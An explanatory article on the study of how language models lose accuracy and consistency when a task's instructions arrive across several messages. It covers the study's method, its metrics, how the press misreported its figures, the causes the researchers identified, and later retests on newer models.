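# Practical advice for chatbot users and builders after the Microsoft–Salesforce study of multi-turn conversations

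## The study and the advice that came out of it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned to reply to text by training on very large amounts of it. Each turn of a conversation is a user's message and the model's reply. The model bases each reply on its context, which is all the text it receives at that moment, usually the whole conversation so far. People seldom put everything they want into the first message. A request that leaves out information the task requires is underspecified, and users tend to supply the missing parts later, one message at a time. But researchers have mostly tested LLMs with one complete instruction and one reply.

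In May 2025, Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research and Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou of Salesforce Research published *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave fifteen models the same tasks, with the instruction either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, a drop the researchers called "lost in conversation".

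Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They kept the experiments and headline numbers and said more about the limits. The award committee, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), chose it from a longlist of 36 as one of two Outstanding Papers, as they reported in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*. Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation*, lists the prize as "Best Paper Award". Committee members discussed the age of the tested models, all from 2025 or earlier, and judged, without new measurements, that the conclusions still applied to the best current models.

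### How the study worked

Laban and colleagues took about 600 instructions from other researchers' benchmarks, which are collections of test problems with known answers. They used 90 to 120 for each of six tasks.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Benchmark | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | pass or fail |
| Database | a query in SQL, the language of databases | Spider | pass or fail |
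| Actions | commands to other software, such as a music player | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | pass or fail |
| Math | the answer to an elementary word problem | GSM8K | pass or fail |
| Data-to-text | a one-sentence caption for a table | ToTTo | 0 to 100, by overlap with a reference caption |
| Summary | a summary, with citations, of about twenty documents | Summary of a Haystack | 0 to 100, for coverage and correct citation |

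The researchers then cut each instruction into shards, short pieces that each carry one element of the original. Their example is a GSM8K problem in which Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 after 5 hours.

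The same problem takes five messages when it is split into shards. The first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. The others give, in the order the paper prints them, the fight with his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. After four messages the problem looks complete, and the answer is 60 divided by 20, or 3 hours. That is correct for the information so far, but the answer to the full problem is 5 hours. The experiment tests whether the model reaches 5 hours after the fifth message, when its own answer of 3 hours is already in the context.

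Another language model, GPT-4o, proposed the shards. The researchers kept an instruction only if it split into at least three shards and a model given all the shards in one message scored at least 80% of what it scored on the original wording, both with the shards in order and with them shuffled. This filter removed instructions that lost information when they were split. The researchers then reviewed and edited every remaining set by hand.

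The conversations were simulated, with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, playing the user. It had the full set of shards and sent at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the tested model's last reply and rewording it lightly. GPT-4o-mini also sorted each reply into one of seven kinds, including clarifying questions, refusals and answer attempts, which are replies that offer a complete solution. If the reply was an answer attempt, the program extracted the answer and scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the shards ran out. Laban and colleagues didn't tell the tested models that information would come in instalments, because they wanted to see the models' default behaviour. They read several hundred of these conversations and found simulator errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

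The main experiment had three settings. In FULL, the model received the original instruction in one message. In SHARDED, it received one shard per turn. In CONCAT, it received all the shards as bullet points in one message. CONCAT served as a control, because if rewording the instruction into shards lowered scores, they would fall there as well. Each of the fifteen models was run on each instruction ten times in each setting, except that two models skipped the summaries, which were too long for them. The more than 200,000 simulated conversations cost around $5,000. Only about a third of them had more than one turn, since all three settings had the same number of runs.

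One scoring rule favoured the SHARDED setting. Laban and colleagues let a model attempt an answer at every turn and counted its best attempt, while in the one-message settings it had only one attempt.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer on one occasion and a bad one on the next. The ten runs per instruction were there to capture this. From the ten scores, $S$, each between 0 and 100, Laban and colleagues computed the ordinary average and two further measures:

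$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude ($A$) is a model's near-best score on an instruction, and unreliability ($U$) is the gap between its near-best and near-worst scores on that instruction. Both are calculated for each instruction and then averaged over many.

Two models can have the same average score but very different aptitude and unreliability. Suppose two models each average 60 over ten pass/fail instructions. The first passes six of them on every run and always fails the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second passes each of nine instructions on six or seven runs out of ten and never passes the last one, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. Users can learn what the first model is good for, but the second model's results on those nine instructions vary from run to run.

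On the four of six tasks that are scored pass/fail, the measures are coarser than they look. With ten runs and percentiles computed by linear interpolation, the usual default in statistical software, the 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. If one run fails, those two scores are 0 and 100, so the 10th percentile is 90 and unreliability is 10. If two runs fail, both scores are 0, so the 10th percentile is 0 and unreliability rises to 100.

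| Passes in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that passes eight times in ten gets the same aptitude and unreliability scores as one that passes twice in ten. Averaged over many pass/fail instructions, unreliability is therefore roughly the percentage of instructions that gave mixed results. An average of 50 means that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed on about half of them. Aptitude can miss large declines in performance, since it stays the same when a model drops from ten passes in ten to two.

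### The results

The headline figure is an average relative drop of 39% from FULL to SHARDED, which Laban and colleagues calculated task by task. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 96.6 on code with the full instruction and 72.6 with the shards, so it kept 75% of its score. On databases it fell from 93.0 to 46.0 and kept 49%. Across all six tasks it kept an average of 62%. The average for all fifteen models was 61%, which gives the 39% drop.

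In CONCAT, the models kept 95.1% of their FULL score. The filter explains part of this, since the researchers had already discarded instructions on which the models did badly when given the shards as a list. But the filter required only 80%, and it cannot explain the gap between 95% and 61%. The shards were worded the same in both settings, and scores fell when the shards arrived one at a time.

Averaged over the models, aptitude fell from about 76 to about 65, a loss that the paper gives as 15% in one place and 16% in another. Unreliability rose from about 24 to about 50, an increase of 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly kept their ability but lost their consistency. They attribute the loss of consistency mainly to answers that the models give too early and that then stay in the conversation. The loss of consistency is well supported, but the claim about ability needs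 the caution from the table above, because a model can become much less likely to succeed before its aptitude score changes at all.

News coverage more often cites a fall from 90% to 65%. These numbers come from the paper's introduction and are not another way of stating the 39% drop, since the fall is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting value. The 90% also can't be an average over all six tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on full instructions, averages only about 78 across them, and every model scores low on captions and summaries. The introduction doesn't break the numbers down. They roughly illustrate what happens to a strong model on tasks it normally does well, but the 39% is better documented.

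### Limits

Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test under controlled conditions, not a measurement of how people and chatbots converse. They name three limits: a program played the user, the conversations were text-only and in English, and all six tasks were analytical, with answers a machine could score. The results therefore do not show whether the same thing happens in creative writing or other open-ended work.

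They nevertheless expect the real effect to be larger than the one they measured, for several reasons. The simulated user stated the goal in the first message and by the last turn had supplied everything the task required, which real users often fail to do. In an earlier experiment they cite, annotators who had to relay a complete instruction through a chat window conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. The simulated user also never misunderstood a term, gave up in frustration or asked for something impossible. The scoring rule also helped the models by allowing extra attempts.

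Some features of the set-up could have the opposite effect. Few people give a request one fact at a time, and Laban and colleagues concede that shards this small may be unrealistic and even adversarial. In a smaller experiment, though, they found that splitting a request into just two messages already caused much of the decline. Another difference, which gets less attention, is that the simulated user rarely objected to a wrong answer and simply sent the next shard, whereas a person who reads "3 hours" may well reply that the snowballs are melting. Finding out whether such corrections rescue a conversation or add to the confusion would take experiments with real people, and this study had none. The authors' expectation is reasonable, but it covers only the direction of the difference and doesn't estimate its size.

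### The coverage of February 2026

When the preprint came out, the AI news site The Decoder covered it in *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds*, which explained the sharding method and passed on the researchers' advice. (A repost by Library Learning Space (2025) is dated 28 May 2025.) The story reported a fall from 90% to 51%, but the paper's lower figure is 65%.

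Wider coverage came nine months later and drew mainly on Windows Central's *Even Microsoft says that AI chatbots get dumber the longer you talk*. Its reporter, Kevin Okemwa, had picked up the story from another site, NeuroNad. He got much of the study right, including the difference between aptitude and unreliability and the chatbots' tendency to answer too soon. But he wrote that researchers "analyzed 200,000+ AI conversations" without mentioning that a program wrote the user's side of them. He also left out the researchers' advice to users.

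Other outlets then worked from Windows Central or from each other. RBC-Ukraine's *AI chatbots get dumber* (2026), dated 23 February, credits Windows Central and adds a new mistake. Directly after reporting the fall from 90% to 65%, it says overall task performance fell by "only 15%", which is the figure for aptitude. 112.ua's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Make Twice as Many Errors in Extended Conversations* retells a report by TSN.ua and turns the 112% into an error rate that "more than doubles". A second 112.ua piece, *Why AI Chatbots Struggle in Long Conversations*, retells Novyny.live and says the rate of unreliable answers rose by 112%. By 2 March, a post on a personal site, *Microsoft Research and Salesforce Reveal Dialogue Reduces LLM Reliability* (2026), had reported the figure as a 112% increase in "errors and failures".

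Unreliability, which rose by 112%, is the spread between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction, not a count of errors. It can rise while errors fall. A model that fails a task on all ten runs has an unreliability of 0. If it improves and passes on five, its errors halve and its unreliability rises to 100. The arithmetic in these reports would be wrong even if unreliability did count errors. When success falls from 90% to 65%, failures rise from 10 to 35 in a hundred, which is three and a half times as many, not twice.

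The phrase "the longer you talk" is a more consequential error, because it changes what a reader would do. Laban and colleagues varied whether the information came at once or in pieces, not how long the conversation was. Their instructions had three to five shards on average, so a typical conversation was over within about five messages. Five of the six tasks usually fitted within 8,000 tokens (around 6,000 English words), and the sixth, writing summaries, stayed under 20,000. The researchers state that they were studying ordinary lengths and not trying to strain the models with long texts. The main experiment applies to someone who describes a spreadsheet formula in three short messages, but not to someone who spends an hour asking a chatbot unrelated questions.

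The most informative of the February reports, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy...*, makes the same mistake, since the rest of its headline blames the loss on chatting "too long". Provenance Brief (2026), an aggregator, lists the story under the same headline on 28 February. The article itself describes the method accurately and reports new results from Laban's team, who repeated the test on newer models and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The headline's "up to" presents 33% as a maximum, but it appears to be an average, as the 39% was.

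### Where each piece of advice comes from

The advice that circulated with the story was to start a new conversation, put every requirement into one message, and not rely on a long chat for critical information.

Laban and colleagues' advice, headed "If time allows, try again", is to start a new conversation when the current one has not produced what the user expected. Giving the same information in a new conversation may work better than sending more messages in the old one, partly because the old one contains the model's mistakes and partly because responses vary randomly between attempts. They do not propose abandoning every chat after a certain number of messages.

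Laban and colleagues also advise users to put everything in one message, in two forms that the press tended to merge. The first, "Consolidate before retrying", means gathering everything the user has asked for into one complete message and starting a new conversation with it. The user can ask the model to do the gathering. This advice is supported by the CONCAT test, where models did almost as well when they received the same shards in a single message. The broader form, to put everything into the first message, follows from the smaller experiment with different numbers of shards, after which the authors wrote that providing all the information at once was "the only effective method to improve reliability". The Decoder reported that finding in 2025 but placed the consolidation at the end of a session, whereas the authors suggest it when a user notices that the model is lost. In the conference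 version, they call both recommendations "cumbersome workarounds" and say that better models should make them unnecessary.

The warning to keep critical information away from chatbots does not come from Laban and colleagues. They tell users to be aware that language models are unreliable, especially over several turns, and give the two recommendations above, without singling out critical information. The closest thing in the February coverage is the end of the Windows Central article, where Okemwa calls it "a great risk" to give up conventional search engines for AI tools, since people may take the output to be accurate. That is the reporter's inference, and it concerns looking things up. None of the study's six tasks required a model to supply facts from memory. The models had to write code, queries, commands and captions, do sums, and summarize documents that the user supplied.

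The study gives the warning some indirect support. Good and bad runs of the same task differed by an average of 50 points, so a user who has had one conversation about a task has seen only one of a wide range of possible results. Nothing in the measurements suggests that the user could tell a bad run from a good one by reading it. This is a reason to check an important answer when the user gave the request in pieces, even over only two or three messages.

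## Why models lose track when a task arrives in pieces

By the fifth message of the snowball problem, the context holds five short statements from the user and four replies from the model. The format shows who wrote each message but not which parts of the replies were guesses or which answers have since turned out wrong.

Laban and colleagues searched the logs of their main experiment for patterns associated with failure. In an appendix, they name four causes: models offer complete answers too early, rely on their earlier wrong answers, neglect the middle turns, and write long replies that add assumptions. They identified these causes by sorting finished conversations rather than by changing one factor at a time, so their figures don't show how much of the failure each cause produces. Later experiments by other researchers come closer to measuring this.

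### Answers offered too early

After the first message, the context holds a goal and almost nothing else. The model can ask for the missing details, or it can fill them in itself and offer a full solution. On four of the six tasks, the models mostly offered a solution straight away, so the timing varied enough to compare only on code and maths. On those two tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns. The average rose with each later fifth, to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4. All fifteen models did better when their first attempt came in the last fifth than in the first, although three did best in the fourth. Laban and colleagues suggest that an early solution has to contain guesses, which then conflict with what the user says later.

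The simulation's rules may exaggerate this pattern. A correct answer ends the conversation, so a correct first attempt always falls in the last turn. If the researchers measured timing against the turns actually taken, as their description suggests, they counted all of these successes as late attempts, even those that came after two messages. That would inflate the 64.4 for the last fifth of the conversation, but it would explain less of the rise across the first four fifths.

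### Reliance on earlier answers

Once the model has answered, the context contains a finished solution as well as the user's messages. When the next piece of the task arrives, models tend to amend that solution instead of starting again, and parts based on a guess can remain. Laban and colleagues looked for this by measuring the length of the answers, excluding any surrounding explanation. First attempts at code, database queries and summaries were about as long as answers in the one-message settings. Later attempts grew longer on average, and the final ones were 20 to 300% longer than one-message answers.

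Some of this growth would have occurred anyway, because only conversations with many shards reach a late attempt, and their instructions are more complicated. Comparing only correct answers reduces this problem. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in SHARDED and 668 in FULL, and correct database queries averaged 129 in SHARDED and 113 in FULL. The extra text did not make these answers wrong, but it suggests that they still contained leftovers from earlier versions.

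*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) traces such leftovers through individual conversations. In one, the small model Qwen3-4B had to work out what John earns from a tree. The tree is 80 feet tall, he can use 80% of it, he cuts that part into 4-foot logs, each log gives 5 planks, and each plank sells for $1.20. The correct answer is $96, from 64 usable feet, 16 logs and 80 planks. But when the model knew only the height, it assumed a trunk 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It carried this figure from reply to reply, arrived at 16.3 logs and answered $97.80. The invented width would have cancelled out when the model divided the usable volume by the volume of one log, but the model had miscalculated the first volume, which should have been 43.6 cubic feet.

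Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors or habits that carry over from a model's earlier replies into later ones. They also found it in GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with UMAP, which draws complicated data as a flat map. The model's code measured the distance between data points with the "jaccard" setting, which suited that plot. When the user then asked for t-SNE, another method for the same purpose, GPT-5.2 rewrote the code but kept "jaccard", which the researchers say the t-SNE routine cannot use. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder, it wrote t-SNE code without the setting.

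A model may keep using old material even after an explicit correction. In another of their conversations, GPT-5.2 had invented the locations from which a program should load parts of a charting library. The user objected and pasted in the correct commands. GPT-5.2 agreed and adopted the commands, but kept the invented locations.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied corrections more systematically in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. In one set-up, the user gives a complete problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one at a time. Models often held on to their original reasoning here too. Early guessing is therefore not the only cause of the problem, since the first message looked complete and the models could not have avoided the error by waiting.

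Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort wrong final answers by origin, and it traced 70 to 90% of them to the model's earlier replies. They had selected problems the model usually solved from a single message, which leaves fewer ordinary reasoning mistakes to count. In a related test, final answers resembled the previous reply about as closely in conversations that succeeded as in those that failed. The models seem to follow their previous reply regardless of its quality.

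### Neglect of the middle turns

The summary task shows which turns a model draws on, because every summary cites its documents. The user supplied a new batch of documents at each turn, and the model updated its summary. In the second turn, the citations divided almost evenly between the two batches. By the eighth, 20% of them went to the newest batch and 13% to the first, but only 8% each to the second and third. An even division would have given each batch about 12%. (The shares add up to 95% because the models also cited documents that did not exist.)

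When the model writes its eighth summary, the context holds eight batches of documents and seven earlier summaries. Each new summary starts from the one before, so a document that the early summaries left out may stay out. Laban and colleagues compare this pattern to a known weakness of models, which use the beginning and end of a long text more than the middle. They add that stronger models showed it less.

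This evidence comes from only one task, which also had the longest texts. A model has little to overlook in five one-line messages about snowballs.

### Long replies, and why reasoning did not help

Longer replies add more of a model's own text to the context. Laban and colleagues ran each model ten times on each instruction and compared its runs with shorter and longer replies. The fifth of runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. The gap was wider on code (55.3 against 42.5) and databases (43.8 against 31.3). Actions was the exception, with 41.5 for the shortest replies and 50.8 for the longest.

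The researchers' explanation is that a short reply is often a single question, whereas a long one fills in details the user never gave. The model may then mistake its own assumptions for the user's requirements. But failure can also lengthen answers, because the model keeps amending a solution that doesn't work.

The researchers offer the same explanation for the two reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. o3 kept 64% of its FULL score and R1 kept 61%, close to the 61% average for all fifteen models, even though reasoning models write out extra working before they reply, which might have helped them notice that something was missing. Their replies were also about 33% longer than those of the other models. Extra working helps a model draw conclusions from the facts it has, but after one message most of the facts are still missing. If the model answers anyway, it can only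 produce a more elaborate guess, which then becomes part of the conversation.

Two models are too few to show that longer replies were the reason, and the researchers call them only a potential cause. But newer tests confirm that reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, whose average score fell from 94.7 to 60.8 when the instructions came in pieces. On *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn dialogue, turning on a model's thinking mode only slightly improved its results in tests of whether it waits to act until the conditions for acting are met.

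### The gap between what users say and what they mean

Liu and colleagues agree that models guess early but don't consider it a mistake. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and that training often penalizes evasive replies. So when a request is incomplete, it makes sense for a model to assume what a typical user would want and offer a provisional answer. They think the trouble starts when the actual user wants something else and writes too briefly to make that clear. A user who adds a detail without comment may mean that the last answer was wrong, but the model treats the message as confirmation.

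The study's simulated user was terse. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which uses the same kind of simulation, reproduces instructions for GPT-4o-mini to play the user. These instructions describe the user as "inherently lazy" and tell the model not to be proactive.

Liu and colleagues put their argument as a formula:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

A chatbot's reply can be treated as the result of two steps. The model settles on what the user intends after reading the context, then replies to that intention. Suppose a model understands only 60% of conversations correctly and solves 95% of the problems it understands. If a misunderstood problem never leads to the right answer, the model succeeds in 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of cases. Solving every problem it understands would raise that only to 60%. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger or better-trained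 models cannot close the gap by themselves, because the context lacks the information needed to determine what the user means. They propose a second model that rewrites the conversation as one explicit request.

Missing information cannot explain the whole drop, however. The model has all the shards by the last turn, and in CONCAT the same shards were enough for 95% of the FULL score. Later in their paper, Liu and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how the user wants them applied. This is harder to dismiss, because in CONCAT Laban and colleagues also told the model to take all the shards into account. In SHARDED, nobody tells the model whether a new fact adds to the earlier ones or replaces them.

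Another conversation from Huang and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. The user asked how much tea there had been at the start of a party. Given that 10 quarts were left and four students had drunk 1.5 quarts each, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 16 quarts. The user then wrote that 16 students each drank 2 quarts. The model replaced the four students with these 16 and answered 42 quarts instead of 48. A person might have misread the message too, but when the researchers hid the model's own replies and left the user's messages unchanged, it counted both groups and answered 48.

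In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran this kind of comparison on 48 of the study's maths problems. Each model answered once with the whole conversation in its context and once with only the user's messages.

| Model | Correct with its own replies | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

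The difference for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be chance, but the differences for the other two models are not. The user's words were identical in both conditions, so unclear wording alone cannot explain the gap. It may explain very little on these problems, because GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout scored about as well here from the fragments alone as they had on maths in FULL (88 and 96), although the prompts and the selection of problems differed.

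Şenol cautions that removing the replies also shortens the context, so the content of the replies may not be the only factor. Earlier replies can also do harm without giving a wrong answer. Şenol's models could reply that they needed more information, and when Mistral-7B's own earlier replies were in the context, it tended to keep replying that way after the last shard.

Liu and colleagues could answer that a user's silence about a wrong answer misleads the model only while that answer is in the context, so removing the replies would also remove the misunderstanding. The study's RECAP setting left the old replies in place but made the request clear with an extra last turn, in which the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restated every shard and asked it to try again. Over four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in SHARDED, 76.6 in RECAP and 90.9 in CONCAT, which had no earlier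 conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. The extra turn recovered only about half of the drop, so unclear intent can explain at most that much in this test, and probably less, since the models also got another attempt.

Liu and colleagues also appear to misread one figure. They report that performance falls by a constant 60% or so in models of all sizes, and they infer that the cause lies outside the models' capacity. But the numbers around 60 in the Microsoft–Salesforce study's results table, which range from 50.5 to 66.1, are the percentages of the FULL score that the models kept, so the losses were 34 to 50%. Liu and colleagues' own introduction gives a decline of about 30%, and the three models they tested lost 36 to 48%. The losses are still fairly similar across models, but a shared tendency to follow earlier replies would explain that equally well.

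Their account is more useful on why models guess, which Laban and colleagues leave largely unexplained. Training for helpfulness is a plausible reason, but neither team tested it, for instance by comparing the same model before and after that training.

### Many turns and long inputs

Models also do worse when their input is very long, even if it all arrives in one message, and headlines about chatting "too long" confuse this with the multi-turn problem. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports tests of 18 models on tasks that stayed equally difficult while the amount of text grew. In one task, the model had to find a sentence about the best writing advice someone got from a college classmate, hidden among unrelated essays or research papers. Scores fell as the text grew, and they fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar. Adding similar but wrong sentences, such as one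 about advice from a college professor, lowered scores further. The position of the sentence made no notable difference, so neglect of the middle is not a general rule for long texts either. The test involved no conversation, so the model had no earlier answers to follow.

The tasks in Laban and colleagues' study were short by comparison, and Huang and colleagues tested directly whether length could cause context pollution. They had GPT-5.2 answer the users' messages in 150 real conversations, and a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged 104 of its 729 replies (14%) to be polluted. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had it answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new replies. If length had been the cause, at least some of the faults should have remained, even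 though some replies would probably have been clean on a second try anyway and an error cannot carry over from text that doesn't contain it.

The two problems therefore need different remedies. With a very long input, it helps to remove material the task doesn't need. Pasting the same 200-page report into a new chat doesn't shorten the input. When a short task has arrived in pieces, there is little to cut, and users do better to restate the whole request in a context without the earlier answers.

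A conversation that runs for hours can suffer from both. In a second experiment, Şenol had models keep track of budgets, warehouse stock and similar records over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions got no harder. When a short, correct summary of the current state replaced the transcript, accuracy stayed more than 50 points higher. The summary shortened the input, removed the old replies and supplied the right figures, so it is unclear which of these raised accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 3 12B kept a long task going for more steps when its context held only the most recent turns. The paper attributes this to the model seeing fewer of its own errors, but the input was also shorter.

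## Which tasks and which models are affected

People can spread many chatbot requests over any number of messages without getting worse answers. Laban and colleagues name three properties that they think make a task vulnerable. The model has to produce new content, not just classify or extract something. The request contains several requirements, at least three according to the conference paper. And each new requirement changes the whole solution instead of adding a part to it.

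A family's travel plan has all three. The hotels, the trains and perhaps the order of the cities have to change if the user mentions in the fourth message that one traveller can't climb stairs. The answers to unrelated questions about German vocabulary don't depend on each other, so it is hardly worth consolidating or starting again.

### Evidence for the three properties

The properties are a hypothesis, and the best evidence for it is a seventh task, translation, on which the models did not get lost. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o translate ten-sentence German documents into English. In SHARDED, each message added two sentences, and the model had to translate everything so far. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in FULL, 43.4 in CONCAT and 42.1 in SHARDED. GPT-4o scored 35.9, 38.5 and 40.9, so it did best when the document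 came in pieces.

Laban and colleagues attribute this to translation being largely episodic, meaning that the model can complete each turn without revising earlier work. For example, the translation of the first two sentences stays correct when the next two arrive. Such turns are common. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of user turns in real conversations stand alone.

The test covered only two models, and BLEU scores would hardly change if a model translated a technical term in two different ways. The test also doesn't show which feature of translation protected the models. They could build the solution by adding to it, but they also never had to guess, because each message contained everything they needed to translate its sentences. Translation did involve new content delivered over several messages, so the test shows that these two features are not enough to cause the problem.

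There is less evidence on how the number of requirements affects the decline. Laban and colleagues found that two messages already cause much of it, but they tested this on 31 instructions with exactly eight shards each, well above the usual three to five. They point out in the conference paper that even the two-message versions were therefore complicated requests, and they expect a more gradual decline with instructions of varying complexity. Someone who forgets one detail of a simple request and adds it in a second message need not assume that the decline will be as large.

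The problem may also occur in tasks that don't require writing something new. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* covers questions that a system can answer by searching documents, which is closer to extracting information than to composing text. Answers got worse when a question arrived in pieces, whether or not the model had the documents. Llama 3.3 70B led Google's Gemma by 5.1 points on complete questions but lost the entire lead in conversation.

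Many requests to agents fall between the extremes, because each message asks for something new but builds on earlier results. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents with an opening request and two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, while GPT-5.4-mini fell 2.1 points from 57.6%. Across the models, scores fell by 2 to 16 points. These drops are small compared with those in the sharded results, but according to the paper, they don't isolate how much relying on the conversation lowers scores. The judge had no access to tool results from earlier requests, so it could not always identify the source of reused information.

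### Results by task

Even among the study's six tasks, the losses varied widely. The table shows the FULL and SHARDED scores of three of the strongest models, and the average share of the FULL score that all the tested models kept in SHARDED.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 → 72.6 | 97.4 → 68.1 | 78.0 → 65.6 | 71% |
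| Data-to-text | 54.6 → 28.6 | 54.8 → 46.2 | 45.6 → 35.1 | 70% |
| Math | 91.7 → 70.7 | 90.2 → 64.3 | 85.4 → 70.0 | 69% |
| Summary | 26.5 → 13.3 | 31.2 → 24.9 | 29.3 → 23.6 | 60% |
| Actions | 94.7 → 62.9 | 97.8 → 36.3 | 95.4 → 33.3 | 56% |
| Database | 93.0 → 46.0 | 97.3 → 43.8 | 93.9 → 34.9 | 41% |

Scores fell most on database queries, where no model kept much more than half of its score. They fell less on code and maths, the two tasks on which models sometimes waited before attempting an answer. This fits the explanation that answering early lowers scores, although four pass/fail tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

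On the Actions task, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were three points apart with complete instructions and 27 points apart with shards. The model that trailed on Actions led on captions, so neither is the better choice on both tasks for a user who explains things bit by bit. Laban and colleagues write that every model did worse on every task, but in their table Cohere's Command A scored slightly higher on captions in SHARDED (27.9) than in FULL (27.7).

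Part of the loss on actions may come from how the task is scored. Many of its instructions require several commands at once, such as one calculation for each of three triangular gardens. A model that issues each command as the user describes each garden fails, even though it has issued all three, because no single reply contains the full set. In an application that runs each command straight away, this would be the right behaviour, and the task would be partly episodic.

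### Models from GPT-5 onward

In a February 2026 retest of all six tasks, Laban's team found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Results improved most on Python code, where some models lost only 10 to 20%. These figures come from The Decoder, since Microsoft's project page gives only the original ones.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The study measured its 39% loss in SHARDED against FULL, whereas The Decoder describes the new test as a comparison with CONCAT. CONCAT scores were about 5% lower than FULL scores, so the original loss was roughly 36% relative to CONCAT. If the 33% is also relative to CONCAT, the loss shrank by about three percentage points with the newer models, not six.

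Liu and colleagues found much larger drops for GPT-5.2. Its score fell between FULL and SHARDED from 83.2 to 39.4 on code, from 96.3 to 49.4 on databases, from 90.2 to 35.6 on actions and from 94.5 to 69.6 on maths. They report a FULL average of 92.7, but the four task scores average 91.1. The SHARDED average of 48.5 is 47% lower than 91.1.

Unlike Laban's test, Liu and colleagues' test left out the caption and summary tasks. This makes little difference, because the original fifteen models' scores fell by about 41% on the remaining four tasks and 39% on all six. Liu and colleagues also revealed the shards in a fixed, logical order, with the problem first and its conditions afterwards, because they believed the original study had shuffled the shards at random. Its simulated user had actually chosen them to fit the model's replies.

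GPT-4o-mini has scores from both tests, which give some idea of how much the order matters. Over the four tasks it averaged 50.4 in the original SHARDED setting and 53.6 in Liu and colleagues' version. In the latter it did better on databases (52.5 against 40.2) and worse on actions (45.5 against 52.4). So a more logical order doesn't prevent low scores, and it is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2 did so badly. Something else in the set-up may have lowered GPT-5.2's scores, because even with complete instructions it scored 13 points below the older GPT-4.1 on code.

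Two larger tests followed in September 2026. Both reuse the study's instructions and score only the model's last reply, which removes the advantage of several attempts. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the four pass/fail tasks. The table shows their results for four recent models alongside those of Liu and colleagues, again with the result for the complete instruction first and the result for the pieces second.

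| Model | Tested by | Code | Database | Actions | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | 83 → 39 | 96 → 49 | 90 → 36 | 95 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Liu and colleagues | 98 → 78 | 94 → 44 | 92 → 42 | 94 → 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Chen, Chen and colleagues | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Chen, Chen and colleagues | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 | 97 → 73 |
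| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Chen, Chen and colleagues | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 | 98 → 56 |
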